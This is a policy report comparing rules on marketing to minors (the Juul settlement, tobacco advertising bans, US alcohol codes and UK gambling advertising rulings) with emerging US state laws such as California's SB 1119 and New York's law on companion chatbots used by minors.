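A parents' campaign group testified that at one school session, with no teacher in the room, the presenter called Juul "totally safe" and demonstrated how to use it. This is one account from the company's opponents, and other sessions may have differed. Congressional Digest's *Juul and the Nicotine Epidemic* (2019) reports that Juul said the programmes taught pupils about the dangers of nicotine addiction and that it no longer ran them.

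The emails are stronger evidence because Juul's own staff wrote them. On 18 May 2018, an executive circulated the paper that the executive said had "ended" Philip Morris's youth campaign, Think Don't Smoke. Colleagues called Juul's programmes "eerily similar" to those of the cigarette makers. The camp invoice and the agreement with one school district date from the following month, so Juul went on paying for access to children after its managers had noticed the resemblance. If the account of the school session is accurate, the session was exploitative recruitment, because it used pupils' trust in their school to sell a product whose dangers the company knew.

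### What the states made Juul stop

On 6 September 2022, 34 states and territories announced a settlement with Juul. The company would pay $438.5 million over six years, or up to $476.6 million if it took ten. The terms include bans on marketing to young people, funding education programmes and showing anyone under 35 in advertisements (Connecticut Attorney General, 2022). The age limit of 35 leaves a wide margin because viewers can easily mistake a 22-year-old model for a teenager. The settlement also bans paid influencers and advertising in outlets whose audience is less than 85% adult (Courthouse News).

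| | 1998 settlement | Federal rules since 2010 | Juul settlement, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that signed | All sellers of cigarettes and smokeless tobacco | Juul |
| Paid promotion by others | No payments for appearances in films, music, videos or games | 30 days' notice to the FDA before using an unlisted medium | No paid influencers or product placement |
| People and images | No cartoons | Black text on white, outside adult publications | Nobody under 35, no cartoons |
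| Audience | No brand sponsorship of events aimed at a significant share of minors | Minors at most 15% of an adult publication's readers, and under 2 million | At least 85% adults |
| Branded goods | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| School programmes | No specific term | No specific term | No funding |

According to WHYY's *Juul to pay nearly $440M to settle states’ teen vaping probe*, Juul had already given up most of the practices the settlement banned, including parties and giveaways. Spread over ten years, the payment averages about $48 million a year, or 2.5% of Juul's $1.9 billion in US sales in the year before the settlement.

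### Do partial bans work?

A ban on television advertising alone may achieve little if companies can move their advertising to magazines. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* summarises two studies that tested this. Saffer and Chaloupka compared 22 mostly rich countries between 1970 and 1992 and found that comprehensive bans strongly reduced cigarette consumption, while limited bans had little effect. Blecher compared 52 countries between 1990 and 2005 and found that both kinds of ban reduced consumption.

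A review in *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries* estimated that a partial ban lowers the number of smokers by 1% and a comprehensive ban by 9%. If these are relative reductions, a 20% smoking rate would fall to 19.8% with a partial ban and 18.2% with a comprehensive one.

A more recent analysis is more favorable to partial bans. According to BMJ Group, researchers pooled 16 studies, most of which covered only partial bans, and found 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting where bans applied. The second figure matters more for minors, who are at the age when people start smoking, but it comes from only four studies. Most of the 16 studies lacked a direct comparison group, so other anti-smoking measures may account for some of the difference.

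Two earlier reviews found weaker evidence that bans worked. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* found too little evidence to estimate an effect. It cites an Australian study in which youth smoking was slightly higher where bans were stronger. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* examined four reviews, none of which found a clear reduction in smoking.

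Comprehensive bans probably reduce smoking, though by less than the largest estimates, since governments that ban all tobacco advertising are likely to be strict about tobacco in other ways. The effect of partial bans is more doubtful and probably depends on which channels stay open.

### Youth smoking and vaping after each step

Daily smoking among US pupils was already falling when the tobacco companies signed the settlement in November 1998. The figures come from NIDA's *Teen Smoking Dropped Dramatically in 2002* (2003). The underlying survey takes place each spring, so the 1998 column predates the settlement.

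| Grade (usual age) | Peak | 1998 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th (13–14) | 10.4% in 1996 | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| 10th (15–16) | 18.3% in 1996 | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| 12th (17–18) | 24.6% in 1997 | 22.4% | 16.9% |

Daily smoking among the youngest group fell by about 8% a year before the settlement and about 13% a year after it. The settlement may have caused the faster fall, but not necessarily through its marketing terms. The University of Michigan's *Teen smoking declines sharply in 2002* notes that cigarette makers raised prices to help pay for the settlement, that several states raised taxes, and that a foundation set up with settlement money ran a large anti-smoking campaign. The survey's researchers considered price an important factor.

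The effect of the 2010 federal rules is harder to isolate, because smoking had already been falling for more than a decade and e-cigarettes were spreading. Monitoring the Future (2025), the latest edition of the same survey, found that 3.4% of 12th-graders had smoked a cigarette in the past 30 days, 15.7% had vaped nicotine, and 21.8% had used some nicotine product. Some teenagers who would once have smoked now vape, so nicotine use has fallen less than smoking has.

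Youth vaping rose and fell within a few years. Science News' *Drop in vaping* reports that 20% of US middle and high school students used e-cigarettes in 2019, the year after Juul stopped its social media advertising, and 6% did in 2024. Between those surveys, the minimum age for buying tobacco rose to 21, the FDA acted against most flavoured cartridges, and the pandemic closed schools, where students had shared devices.

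The 2022 settlement limited only Juul, and young people had other brands to choose from. By 2024, Elf Bar, a disposable e-cigarette, had nearly three times as many young users in the United States as Juul. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *National Survey Shows Long-Term Drop in Youth Tobacco Use* (2026) reports that about 90% of young people who used e-cigarettes or nicotine pouches in 2025 chose flavoured ones.

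The FDA has since begun to rely on age checks built into the product. Its *National Youth Tobacco Survey* announcement describes four flavoured e-cigarettes that the agency authorised on condition that the device checks the user's identity, pairs with a phone and repeatedly confirms that the same adult is using it. These checks are far stricter than the birth-date box on many companion apps.

### Where the marketing went

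After the 1998 settlement, cigarette makers could still put up small signs outside shops, advertise in magazines, offer adults coupons, and sponsor events under a corporate name that did not include a cigarette brand. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the largest companies' spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, and most of the 2003 total went to price discounts. These discounts partly offset the price rises that were discouraging young smokers.

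Shops became more important for tobacco marketing as billboards disappeared. *Point-of-sale tobacco promotion and youth smoking*, a pooled analysis, found that young people who saw more tobacco promotion in shops had 1.6 times the odds of having tried smoking. Nearly all the studies measured exposure and smoking at the same time, so the link may partly exist because teenagers who smoke have more reason to visit those shops. *Global Evidence on the Association between POS Advertising Bans and Youth Smoking* found that youth smoking was 27% lower in countries that banned such advertising, although those countries may differ in other ways.

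Juul adapted in a similar way. As its images became more muted, it used more hashtags, so its posts still appeared beside its customers' memes and jokes. An AI company that could no longer pay student creators might likewise put the money into ambassadors or free school accounts, and a regulator that watched only TikTok would miss the change and conclude that the restriction had worked.

### What the internal documents proved

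The 1998 agreement required the companies to post documents from the lawsuits online, along with many from later smoking cases, and keep them there until June 2010. The companies could withhold trade secrets and legally privileged papers. Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* says the public gained access to "many millions" of internal documents.

Some documents were already public through the lawsuits. The Vermont Attorney General describes one from a separate case in Minnesota, which showed that Philip Morris had supplied products for use in *The Muppet Movie*. A viewer could have noticed a cigarette in the film but would not have known that the manufacturer had provided it.

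The Juul documents showed the fees, the contracts and what managers knew on particular dates. Journalists investigating AI study apps have had only public posts to work from. A similar disclosure from an AI company could include the audience data creators supplied and the number of recruits the company later classed as minors.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nicotine is addictive and has no educational use, and US shops cannot legally sell it to minors. Most AI assistants differ on all three points. Heavy use of companion chatbots looks more like dependence, but the evidence that chatbots are addictive is much weaker than the evidence for nicotine.

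These differences change how a regulator should measure success. Any fall in youth smoking is good news, so researchers can judge tobacco rules by counting smokers. But a marketing rule that halved the number of teenagers using chatbots might protect some from harmful companions while depriving others of help with algebra. A regulator would need to count specific harms, such as sexual conversations or unwanted subscriptions, which are harder to survey than smoking.

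The ban on funding education programmes is also poorly suited to AI companies. Health teachers could provide nearly everything Juul offered schools without the company's money, so pupils lost almost nothing when the payments ended. The same ban on AI companies would stop them from funding the teachers' union academy, which the union itself sought.

Price is also a weaker tool for limiting chatbot use. Governments can tax cigarettes, but teenagers can use many chatbots for free. The four companies that signed the 1998 settlement dominated the cigarette market, whereas a single developer can launch a companion app, so an agreement with the largest AI companies could leave out the apps that worry parents most.

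The comparison with tobacco fits best for products that companies restrict to adults, such as some companion apps and AI agents. A company that sets a minimum age of 18 has little justification for paying to reach 15-year-olds, even if no law forbids selling to them. But a company's own terms are a weaker barrier than a criminal or licensing law, and the company can change them quickly.

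## How do alcohol and gambling rules limit advertising to minors?

US alcohol companies follow voluntary codes that allow an advertisement only where at least 73.8% of the audience is likely to be 21 or older. UK gambling rules also restrict content, and since October 2022 they have barred advertisements from featuring people or images that appeal strongly to under-18s. Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium have banned much or nearly all gambling advertising. Most rules short of a ban depend on knowing viewers' ages, but social media platforms have poor information about age. Evidence on how many minors still see the advertising is limited, and much of it comes from industry.

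### The 73.8% threshold for alcohol

The threshold comes from the 2020 US census, as Saunders (2026) explains in *The Ad Code*, an article for the Beer Institute, the brewers' trade association. It is about the share of Americans who are 21 or older, so an audience passes if it is no younger than the country as a whole. DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) sets the same figure for spirits. (DISCUS, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States, represents spirits makers.)

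The threshold was 50% when the Federal Trade Commission urged companies to exceed it in its 1999 report *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry*. By 2003 the beer code required 70%, according to *Striking a Balance*. The later increases mostly reflect an ageing population. Brewbound's *BI Updates Advertising Code, Including Social Media Content Compliance Language* reports that the beer threshold was 71.6% under the 2010 census and rose to 73.6%, then 73.8%, under the 2020 census.

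Suppose a spirits company pays a creator with a million followers. The largest number of followers under 21 that the code allows is:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.738) = 262,000

If those followers were spread evenly across ages 13 to 20, about 164,000 would be minors. The code is voluntary, so a company that exceeded the limit would normally be breaking a promise to its trade association rather than a law.

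The threshold is loose for social media because the 26.2% of Americans under 21 include babies and small children, who don't follow anyone on Instagram. Among Americans aged 13 and over, about 12% are under 21. The creator in the example could therefore have twice the normal share of underage followers and still comply. *Striking a Balance* analyzes how alcohol companies could rearrange their advertising to keep the youth audience to 15%, which is also the maximum share of minors that US tobacco rules allow in an adult publication's readership.

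Under the DISCUS code, advertisers can also avoid the threshold by using any platform that can limit an advertisement to users aged 21 and over, whatever the platform's overall audience. If platforms had accurate ages for their users, this rule would be stricter than the threshold, because nobody under 21 would see the advertisement.

A company can apparently apply the 73.8% threshold to a whole platform. DISCUS's *Social Media Platform Alcohol Policies and Demographic Data* lists Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Twitch among the platforms that meet it overall. A company could then hire a TikTok creator whose followers were mostly 16 and satisfy the audience rule, because TikTok as a whole satisfies it. The code's separate content rule, which forbids advertising that primarily appeals to people under 21, might still exclude that creator.

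The beer and spirits codes have specific rules for creators. Brewbound reports that the beer code requires creators who post at a brewer's request to restrict the post to people of drinking age, but only "if available" on the platform. The spirits code requires models to be at least 25, but influencers whom the intended audience would recognise need only be of legal age and look it. A spirits company can therefore pay a popular 21-year-old creator but not an unknown 21-year-old model. This exemption makes sense for verifying age, but the creator probably has more teenage followers than the model.

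In January 2026 the Beer Institute (2026) extended its code to alcohol-free drinks sold under beer brands. Advertising for these drinks can familiarise teenagers with a beer brand before they are old enough to buy beer. The Taiwanese experiment on labels used such a drink.

### How false ages change the result

The UK also has an audience threshold. *Age-restricted ads online*, guidance from the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), says companies may not advertise alcohol or most gambling in any medium where more than 25% of the audience is under 18. CAP writes the advertising code that the ASA enforces. For a paid post by a creator, the ASA looks at the followers of that creator's account rather than the platform's average audience. A creator with a million followers could therefore promote alcohol even if 250,000 of them were minors, but the guidance also expects advertisers to use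 whatever age filters the platform offers.

Platforms mostly rely on the ages users enter, and many children enter a false one. In a gambling ruling, the ASA cites a 2022 survey of 1,000 social media users aged 8 to 17 by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Of those with at least one account, 32% had a registered age of 18 or over.

That rate is high enough to turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a creator's statistics show that 180,000 of a million followers, or 18%, are under 18. If another 32% of the creator's young followers are registered as adults, the 180,000 are only 68% of the true number:

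180,000 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 265,000

The true share is about 26.5%, which is over the 25% limit. On the same assumption, any creator whose statistics show more than 17% is also over the limit. The rate will differ between platforms and creators, and advertisers have no easy way to find it out.

Other figures conflict even more. X told the ASA that minors made up only about 1% of its UK users. In a ruling on a different post, the ASA cited an Ofcom estimate that X reached 1.4 million people aged 15 to 17 in May 2023, or 60% of those online. If both figures were right, X would have 140 million users in a country of about 70 million people. Ofcom's estimate may include people who read posts without an account, and X's figure presumably leaves out children who lied about their age. When Ofcom surveyed parents, they reported that only 17% of 16- and 17-year-olds used X, so an advertiser could choose among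 very different figures.

In 2025, the ASA considered a TikTok video by the reality television star Lucinda Strafford, marked "ad", that showed a vending machine full of drinks from the British company Au Vodka arriving at her house. Au Vodka supplied a screenshot of her followers' ages, which it believed showed that all of them were adults. The ASA noticed that the screenshot had no figure for ages 13 to 17 and ruled that the company had taken too little care.

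TikTok's own policy made the breach hard to avoid. Because TikTok banned alcohol advertising in the UK, it offered alcohol companies no tool to hide such a post from minors. When the post went up despite the ban, it therefore had no age filter.

### The UK's appeal test for gambling

The UK's appeal test for gambling limits what an advertisement can show even when the audience is almost entirely adult, while an audience threshold places few limits on content. CAP's *Enforcement Notice Gambling ads with strong appeal to under 18s* quotes the rule, which forbids gambling advertisements "likely to be of strong appeal to children or young persons". Gambling advertisements also may not include anyone who appeals strongly to under-18s or whose example under-18s are likely to follow.

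Before October 2022, the UK code banned only content of "particular" appeal to under-18s, meaning content likely to appeal more to them than to adults, according to ASA's *CAP and BCAP update guidance on protecting under-18s* (2025). A Premier League striker would often have passed that test, since adults admire strikers as much as children do. Under the new test, all that matters is whether the striker appeals strongly to children. US spirits makers still use a standard close to the old British one. Their code bars content with special attractiveness to people under 21 "beyond the general attractiveness" it has for adults.

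ASA's *New content restrictions on gambling and lotteries ads* gave examples of what the 2022 rule would exclude, including sportspeople well known to under-18s, popular video games and stars of reality shows such as *Love Island*. Au Vodka was free to hire Strafford, but the rule would probably have barred a bookmaker from doing so.

In 2025, CAP added a numerical threshold to the test. As a rule of thumb, a person appeals strongly to minors if at least 100,000 social media accounts registered to under-18s follow them across all platforms. The ASA can still find strong appeal below that number, or decide there is none above it. Because the threshold is a count and not a percentage, the most famous people are the most likely to reach it, even if most of their followers are adults.

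### How the ASA has applied it

In February 2023 the bookmaker Sky Bet promoted a tweet with a clip of Gary Neville, a former England footballer and now a television pundit, discussing who would win the league. Sky Bet had limited the promotion to users registered as over 25. It argued that Neville had retired in 2011 and was as well known for his politics as for football. Only 1% of his followers on X and 5% on Instagram were registered as under 18.

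The ASA accepted that Neville's television work and business interests were aimed at adults, but ruled against Sky Bet anyway. The small percentages still came to about 135,000 accounts, and the ASA had no data for his 963,400 TikTok followers. The age filter was not enough, because children can register as adults. The ASA said Sky Bet could have used Neville if it had shown the clip only to people who had passed a robust age check.

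In its Betway ruling, published in May 2026, the ASA rejected a complaint about the retired Arsenal striker Thierry Henry. Henry had 4.32 million Instagram followers, of whom 177,120 were registered as under 18, more than Neville had. But only 11% of his followers lived in the UK, so Betway applied that share to his under-18 followers and estimated that 19,483 of them lived there. The ASA accepted this method as reasonable and concluded that Henry did not appeal strongly to British minors.

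The ASA made no such adjustment for Neville. If more than about a quarter of his young followers lived abroad, excluding them would also have brought the documented count below 100,000. The decision may well have been right, since he works for British broadcasters and the missing TikTok figures might have made up the difference. But whether a celebrity passes can depend on how the company counts followers, which gives an advantage to bookmakers with good analysts.

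The case closest to the marketing of AI apps involved Mia Mon, a 27-year-old creator. The betting company Midnite paid her for a TikTok video about a cosy Friday night in, with a bath, candles, cooking and a bingo-style game on her television. A 13-year-old boy saw it in his feed in January 2026, and his parent complained. The ASA counted her under-18 followers:

| Platform | Followers | Share under 18 | Under-18 accounts |
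|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 409,100 | 9.6% | 39,274 |
| Instagram | 193,000 | 9% | 17,370 |
| Twitch (inactive) | 54,400 | about 8% | about 4,400 |
| Total | 656,500 | about 9% | about 61,000 |

The total was well below 100,000, and the ASA considered her subjects, such as travel and food, more adult than youthful, so it rejected the complaint. Correcting for false ages at Ofcom's rate would raise the total to about 90,000, still below 100,000.

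Midnite had labelled the video "#ad" and "Paid partnership", so the gambling advertisement that a 13-year-old saw met the disclosure rule as well as the appeal test. The appeal test also counts under-18 followers separately for each creator, so a company that hired ten people like Mia Mon could reach up to 610,000 under-18 accounts (fewer if the same teenagers follow several of them) without any single post looking like a problem. UGC campaigns use accounts with few or no followers, so the test would barely detect them.

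The ASA has been stricter about which posts count as advertising. Midnite had also posted a joke on its own X page, without paying anyone, that showed the footballer Son Heung-Min with a trophy and a caption about winning £8.10 from a 30p bet. Midnite called it football humour, but the ASA treated it as advertising and ruled against it. *Offside* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes a similar decision against Oddschecker, which compares bookmakers' odds but takes no bets, over posts with pictures of Harry Kane and Erling Haaland.

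Rulings are least predictable for content that doesn't feature a well-known person. In June 2025 the ASA ruled against a Ladbrokes promotion called "Ladbucks" because the name and the coin images might remind children of the currencies in the games *Fortnite* and *Roblox*. It reversed the decision on appeal in April 2026, according to MediaWrites' *ASA reverses Ladbrokes Ladbucks ruling on appeal*.

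### Countries that banned most gambling advertising

Italy avoids these judgements by banning nearly all gambling advertising. Its "Dignity Decree" of 2018 covers television, the press, the internet and sponsorship, with exceptions such as some lotteries. The fine is 20% of the value of the advertising or sponsorship, with a minimum of €50,000. Companies have got around part of the ban by promoting related brands. In the 2024–25 season, the football club Inter Milan wore shirts with the name Betsson Sport, a sports-news brand that belongs to a betting group.

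In June 2022 the Netherlands barred well-known figures, such as footballers and influencers, from gambling advertisements. A year later it banned "untargeted" advertising for online gambling, which means television, radio, newspapers and posters. Companies can still advertise online if they can show that at least 95% of the people they reach are 24 or older. An audience of one million could therefore include at most 50,000 people under 24, compared with the 262,000 under 21 that the US alcohol codes allow. Gambling sponsorship of sports clubs ended in July 2025.

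Belgium banned gambling advertising on television, radio, social media and in public places from July 2023, and in stadiums from 2025. It gave professional clubs until 2028 to remove gambling sponsors from their shirts. The national lottery was exempt. The long transition gives clubs time to replace the income, but a child who was 10 when the ban began will be about 15 by the shirt deadline.

### Where Australia and the UK stood in late 2026

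Australia's Parliament passed new limits on gambling advertising in August 2026 (Dawson, 2026, *Australian Parliament passes Interactive Gambling Amendment Bill*). The main change restricts television to three gambling advertisements an hour between 6am and 8.30pm. In *The strongest ever gambling reforms*, the economist Quiggin (2026) calls this welcome but weak, and points out that companies could switch to 60-second advertisements. Three of these would fill up to a fifth of the 15 to 18 minutes an hour that commercial channels normally give to advertising and other non-programme content.

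Quiggin also writes that after earlier Australian limits in 2013 and 2018, the industry moved its advertising from sports broadcasts to general programmes. Cigarette companies did much the same when they could no longer advertise on billboards.

AdNews' *Gambling advertising laws tightened further* (2026) reports that the Australian changes also restrict the direct marketing of inducements, including a 14-day ban after a person registers with a betting company. These measures mostly protect adults who already bet. *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register* (Evans, 2026) reports that the government added a register for opting out of gambling advertising, although an inquiry had warned that it would be ineffective. An opt-out is particularly weak protection for minors, since a 14-year-old who enjoys betting clips has no reason to use it. Young Witness' *Fewer ads,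 but no ban* warned that children might still see the advertisements.

In September 2026, a House of Lords committee called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising in the UK (UK Parliament, *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report*, 2026). Its case rested mostly on adults, and it estimated that 1.0 to 1.5 million adults in Great Britain have a gambling problem. The government rejected most of the proposals in November but agreed to close a legal gap that limits what ministers can do about online gambling advertisements (Bjoerck, *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban*, 2026). The UK had also consulted on banning sponsorship by unlicensed gambling companies, and ADPH, a body for directors of public health, responded in September. At the end of 2026, the appeal test and the 25% rule were still the UK's main protections for minors.

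### Who enforces the rules

The US spirits industry enforces its own advertising code. The DISCUS Code Review Board has at least five members, all of them DISCUS directors or people the directors choose. If the board finds a violation, it "urges" the advertiser to change or withdraw the advertisement and publishes the decision. A company that fixes the problem within three business days of an informal complaint stays anonymous and avoids a review. Companies also audit a random sample of their own placements twice a year.

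Brewers use a review board from outside the industry. In 2023 the board considered Bud Light's posts with the influencer Dylan Mulvaney and found no violation, but urged the Beer Institute to examine the role of influencers. Two months later, the institute's updated code defined "influencer" for the first time. The institute had begun revising the code before the decision, but said the decision gave it more to consider.

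DISCUS argues that its code is stricter than anything the US government could impose, because the First Amendment protects advertising. This is a serious argument, since the same protection has kept the FDA from fully enforcing its rule requiring black text on a white background in tobacco advertisements. Industry boards can also act quickly, and DISCUS tries to begin considering complaints against its members within a week. But a board can only do what its members will tolerate, and a company that has never joined can ignore it.

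The UK's Advertising Standards Authority has features of both an industry board and a public regulator. The advertising industry funds it through a levy, but it can investigate companies without their consent. It can order an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine anyone. Its rulings matter to bookmakers because it can refer them to the Gambling Commission, the public body that issues their licences. Companies whose products need no licence do not face that threat.

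The ASA can be slow. It first ruled on the Neville tweet eight months after it appeared and published the final version two years later, in October 2025. A TikTok video usually has its effect within a week. The Lords committee wanted the Gambling Commission to replace the ASA as the main regulator of gambling advertising (Evans, 2026, *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising*). The Commission can take away licences, so companies would probably fear it more, but it would face the same arguments about who appeals to children.

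### What minors still see

The alcohol industry's compliance figures mostly measure precautions. IARD's *Partnering with digital platforms for age assurance*, from an alliance of large alcohol producers, reported that members were on track for 95% compliance with five safeguards by the end of 2024. The safeguards include an age check and a responsible-drinking message on the brand's own channels. A company could meet all five even if a creator it paid reached thousands of 15-year-olds on TikTok.

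The World Federation of Advertisers (2025), which runs an alcohol marketing scheme in the EU, called its monitoring results "encouraging". But its members agreed to further voluntary commitments on influencers and sponsorship in June 2025, which suggests that their existing commitments could have been stronger in those areas.

For UK gambling, the ASA uses an AI system to scan about 10,000 paid online advertisements a month from licensed operators, and experts review the risky ones. CAP says that it and the ASA "occasionally" find breaches, but it gives no rate. If the ASA published how many of these advertisements broke the rules each month, outsiders could see whether the enforcement campaign it began in June 2026 was working. The scan doesn't cover unlicensed operators or unpaid posts, such as those about Henry, Son, Kane and Haaland. A researcher at the University of Bristol brought the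 complaints about Henry and Son.

The advertising code also does not cover sponsorship deals. In October 2025 the ASA ruled against a Betway advertisement that showed Chelsea's logo on fans' scarves and shirts, but fans could still see a bookmaker's name on the boards around the pitch while watching a match.

A better measure would count what minors see. Researchers could repeat the Slovak-led audit of TikTok for alcohol and gambling posts, before and after a rule changes. They could also run it in the Netherlands and the UK at the same time, to compare the Dutch ban on famous people in ads with the UK's test of whether each person appeals to minors.

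The table compares the US alcohol codes with the UK gambling rules.

| | Alcohol (US industry codes) | Gambling (UK advertising code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | Trade association members and the creators they pay; the spirits code also claims to cover non-members | Gambling companies, the creators they pay, and affiliates such as odds-comparison sites |
| What is restricted | Placement where less than 73.8% of the audience is 21 or older, unless a platform limits the advertisement to that age group; content that appeals primarily to under-21s | Media where more than 25% of the audience is under 18; people and content with strong appeal to under-18s, even in unpaid posts |
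| Who enforces | Review boards set up by the trade associations | The ASA, which can refer companies to the Gambling Commission |
| What is measured | Expected age of the audience, with companies auditing their own placements twice a year | Under-18 follower accounts, case by case; about 10,000 paid advertisements scanned each month |

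## Which laws already govern the marketing of AI products to minors?

Most laws on AI and minors regulate how a chatbot behaves with young users. California will also limit the advertisements a minor sees inside the chat. Promoting the chatbot itself, such as through a paid TikTok video or a referral payment, falls mainly under general laws against deceptive and unfair selling.

| What the rule reaches | Example | Main rules in the US |
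|---|---|---|
| The product's behaviour | A chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it loves her | State chatbot laws |
| Advertising inside the product | A shoe advertisement appears in her chat | California's SB 1119 |
| Promotion of the product | A student is paid to recommend the chatbot to her | General consumer-protection law |

### How many states have chatbot laws

At least 13 US states had laws on companion-style chatbots by the end of October 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted 12 by mid-2026, and Hawaii's governor signed a bill soon afterwards. The 12 states in that count all require companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service.

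Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts more widely, listing 16 laws in 15 states, including Utah's law on mental-health chatbots. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* adds Tennessee, which makes 16 states. California and New York passed laws in the autumn, but the number of states stays the same because both already had one.

Many of these laws may not cover the products that teenagers use most. According to MultiState, most exempt virtual assistants, customer-service tools and AI features in video games, and assistants reach about six times as many teenagers as companions do. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to get state rules worded to exclude some of their key products.

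Gluck and Fryc compare the laws on 19 features, from age checks to audits. Their tracker has a column for advertisements within chatbot conversations but not for advertisements that promote a chatbot. Provisions on the latter are therefore probably rare, although a law could contain one that the tracker doesn't record.

### California's SB 1119

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. In 2025 he had vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors any chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), OpenAI and Common Sense Media then jointly proposed a ballot measure but dropped it after child-safety groups objected.

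The law covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT and Gemini arguably fit that description, whatever their makers call them.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies either determine users' ages or treat everybody as a child. A company that determines ages relies first on the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store sends to each app under another California law. The bracket depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device. A parent who enters a child's real age therefore makes it harder for the child to lie to each app, but a 14-year-old who sets up a phone as an adult would probably still pass as one.

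For users under 18, the company must apply four default settings that only a parent with a linked account can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next (with looser rules for 16- and 17-year-olds).
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
- Total use is at most two hours a day.

Character.AI's users spent an average of two hours a day on the app, so the two-hour daily limit would mostly affect its heavier users. The notification rule would stop a companion app from sending "I miss you" to a child's phone, but it doesn't mention email, which Seewa AI uses to contact inactive users.

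Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also may not ask for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A companion that told a 15-year-old to subscribe to keep talking to it would clearly break this rule. One that only mentioned that subscribers get faster replies probably would not, even though the child might take it to mean the same thing.

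### Advertising inside the chat

SB 1119 bans "cross-context behavioral advertising" to children, which means choosing advertisements based on a person's activity on other companies' websites and apps. Companies also may not use personal information from a child's conversations to target advertisements to that child. They can still show advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location or device, or on a product interest the child expressed in the session. They may not build a profile from this information and must label every advertisement clearly.

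Personal disclosures will be hard to distinguish from expressed interests. A company can show a shoe advertisement to a 14-year-old who writes that she needs running shoes, but it cannot use her statement that she hates her body to sell her a diet plan. If she writes that she wants running shoes because she hates her body, the company's advertising system would have to respond to the first half of the sentence and ignore the second.

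The labelling rule and the limits on targeting don't cover recommendations that a user explicitly asks for, so a chatbot can name a product when a pupil asks which study app is best. That exception is reasonable, since a chatbot that refused to answer would be useless for shopping, but it becomes a problem if a company pays to be recommended. A paid recommendation would presumably count as advertising and need a label.

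Lawmakers weakened the advertising rule over the summer. The 25 June version required measures to prevent chatbots from "facilitating product advertisements during chats" at all, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill at the time as too prescriptive.

The rule may change little at first for ChatGPT, the largest assistant. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in it in early 2026, the company said it would not show them to users it believed to be under 18. The rule matters more to companion apps such as Character.AI, which by August 2026 was earning nearly half its revenue from advertising.

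### Dates, audits and penalties

| Date | What starts under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Duty to determine users' ages, since the clause sets no later date |
| 1 July 2027 | Default settings, limits on behaviour and advertising, risk assessments |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general to open a public complaints system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of large companies |
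| 1 January 2032 | Audits extend to companies with revenue under $500 million a year |

SB 1119 seems to leave a gap in California's protections for minors who use chatbots. The state's 2025 chatbot law required companies to remind users they knew were minors to take breaks, and to take measures against sexually explicit images. SB 1119 deletes those duties with no delay, so they presumably end on 1 January 2027, six months before the new ones begin. Companies may well keep the old protections, but between January and July the state would have to rely on other laws to require them.

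The $500 million annual revenue threshold for audits excludes most companion apps. Character.AI's revenue in its best reported month would come to about $64 million over a year. Until 2032, the audits will mainly cover companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, not the small developers whose apps teenagers moved to after Character.AI banned them. The other duties apply to companies of any size.

Audits will also reveal less than they would have under the June version, which would have sent every report to the attorney general and given researchers access to anonymised audit data. Under the final law, the attorney general receives a summary, can obtain the full report only for cause, and must keep it confidential. The public gets a high-level summary on the company's website.

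Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can sue too, but only if a child suffers actual harm, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Fees for a $9.99 monthly subscription would take more than eight years to exceed that amount.

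### New York and Colorado

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. Its text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to a minor. Among other things, the chatbot may not imply that it is alive or has a relationship with the user, flatter the user, or make emotional appeals. It also may not use personal matters the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The law never mentions advertising, but together these rules would block most of the techniques companion apps use to win back or upsell a child.

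New York's age-check requirements are stricter than California's. A company can't take a user's word that they are an adult, and it must offer more than one way to prove it, including one that doesn't require a government identity document or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Until the company has checked a user's age, it must treat the user as a minor.

New York's definition is also broader, since it covers any generative AI that holds a conversation and adapts to the user. A tutor that can answer only maths questions might qualify for the exemption for single-purpose tools, but ChatGPT would not. Companies can still offer minors a version without the twelve features, so the state's Business Council exaggerated when it argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New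 Restrictions in NY Bill*. But an assistant that can't express an opinion or remember what worried a user the day before would be noticeably less useful, and some companies may prefer to exclude minors.

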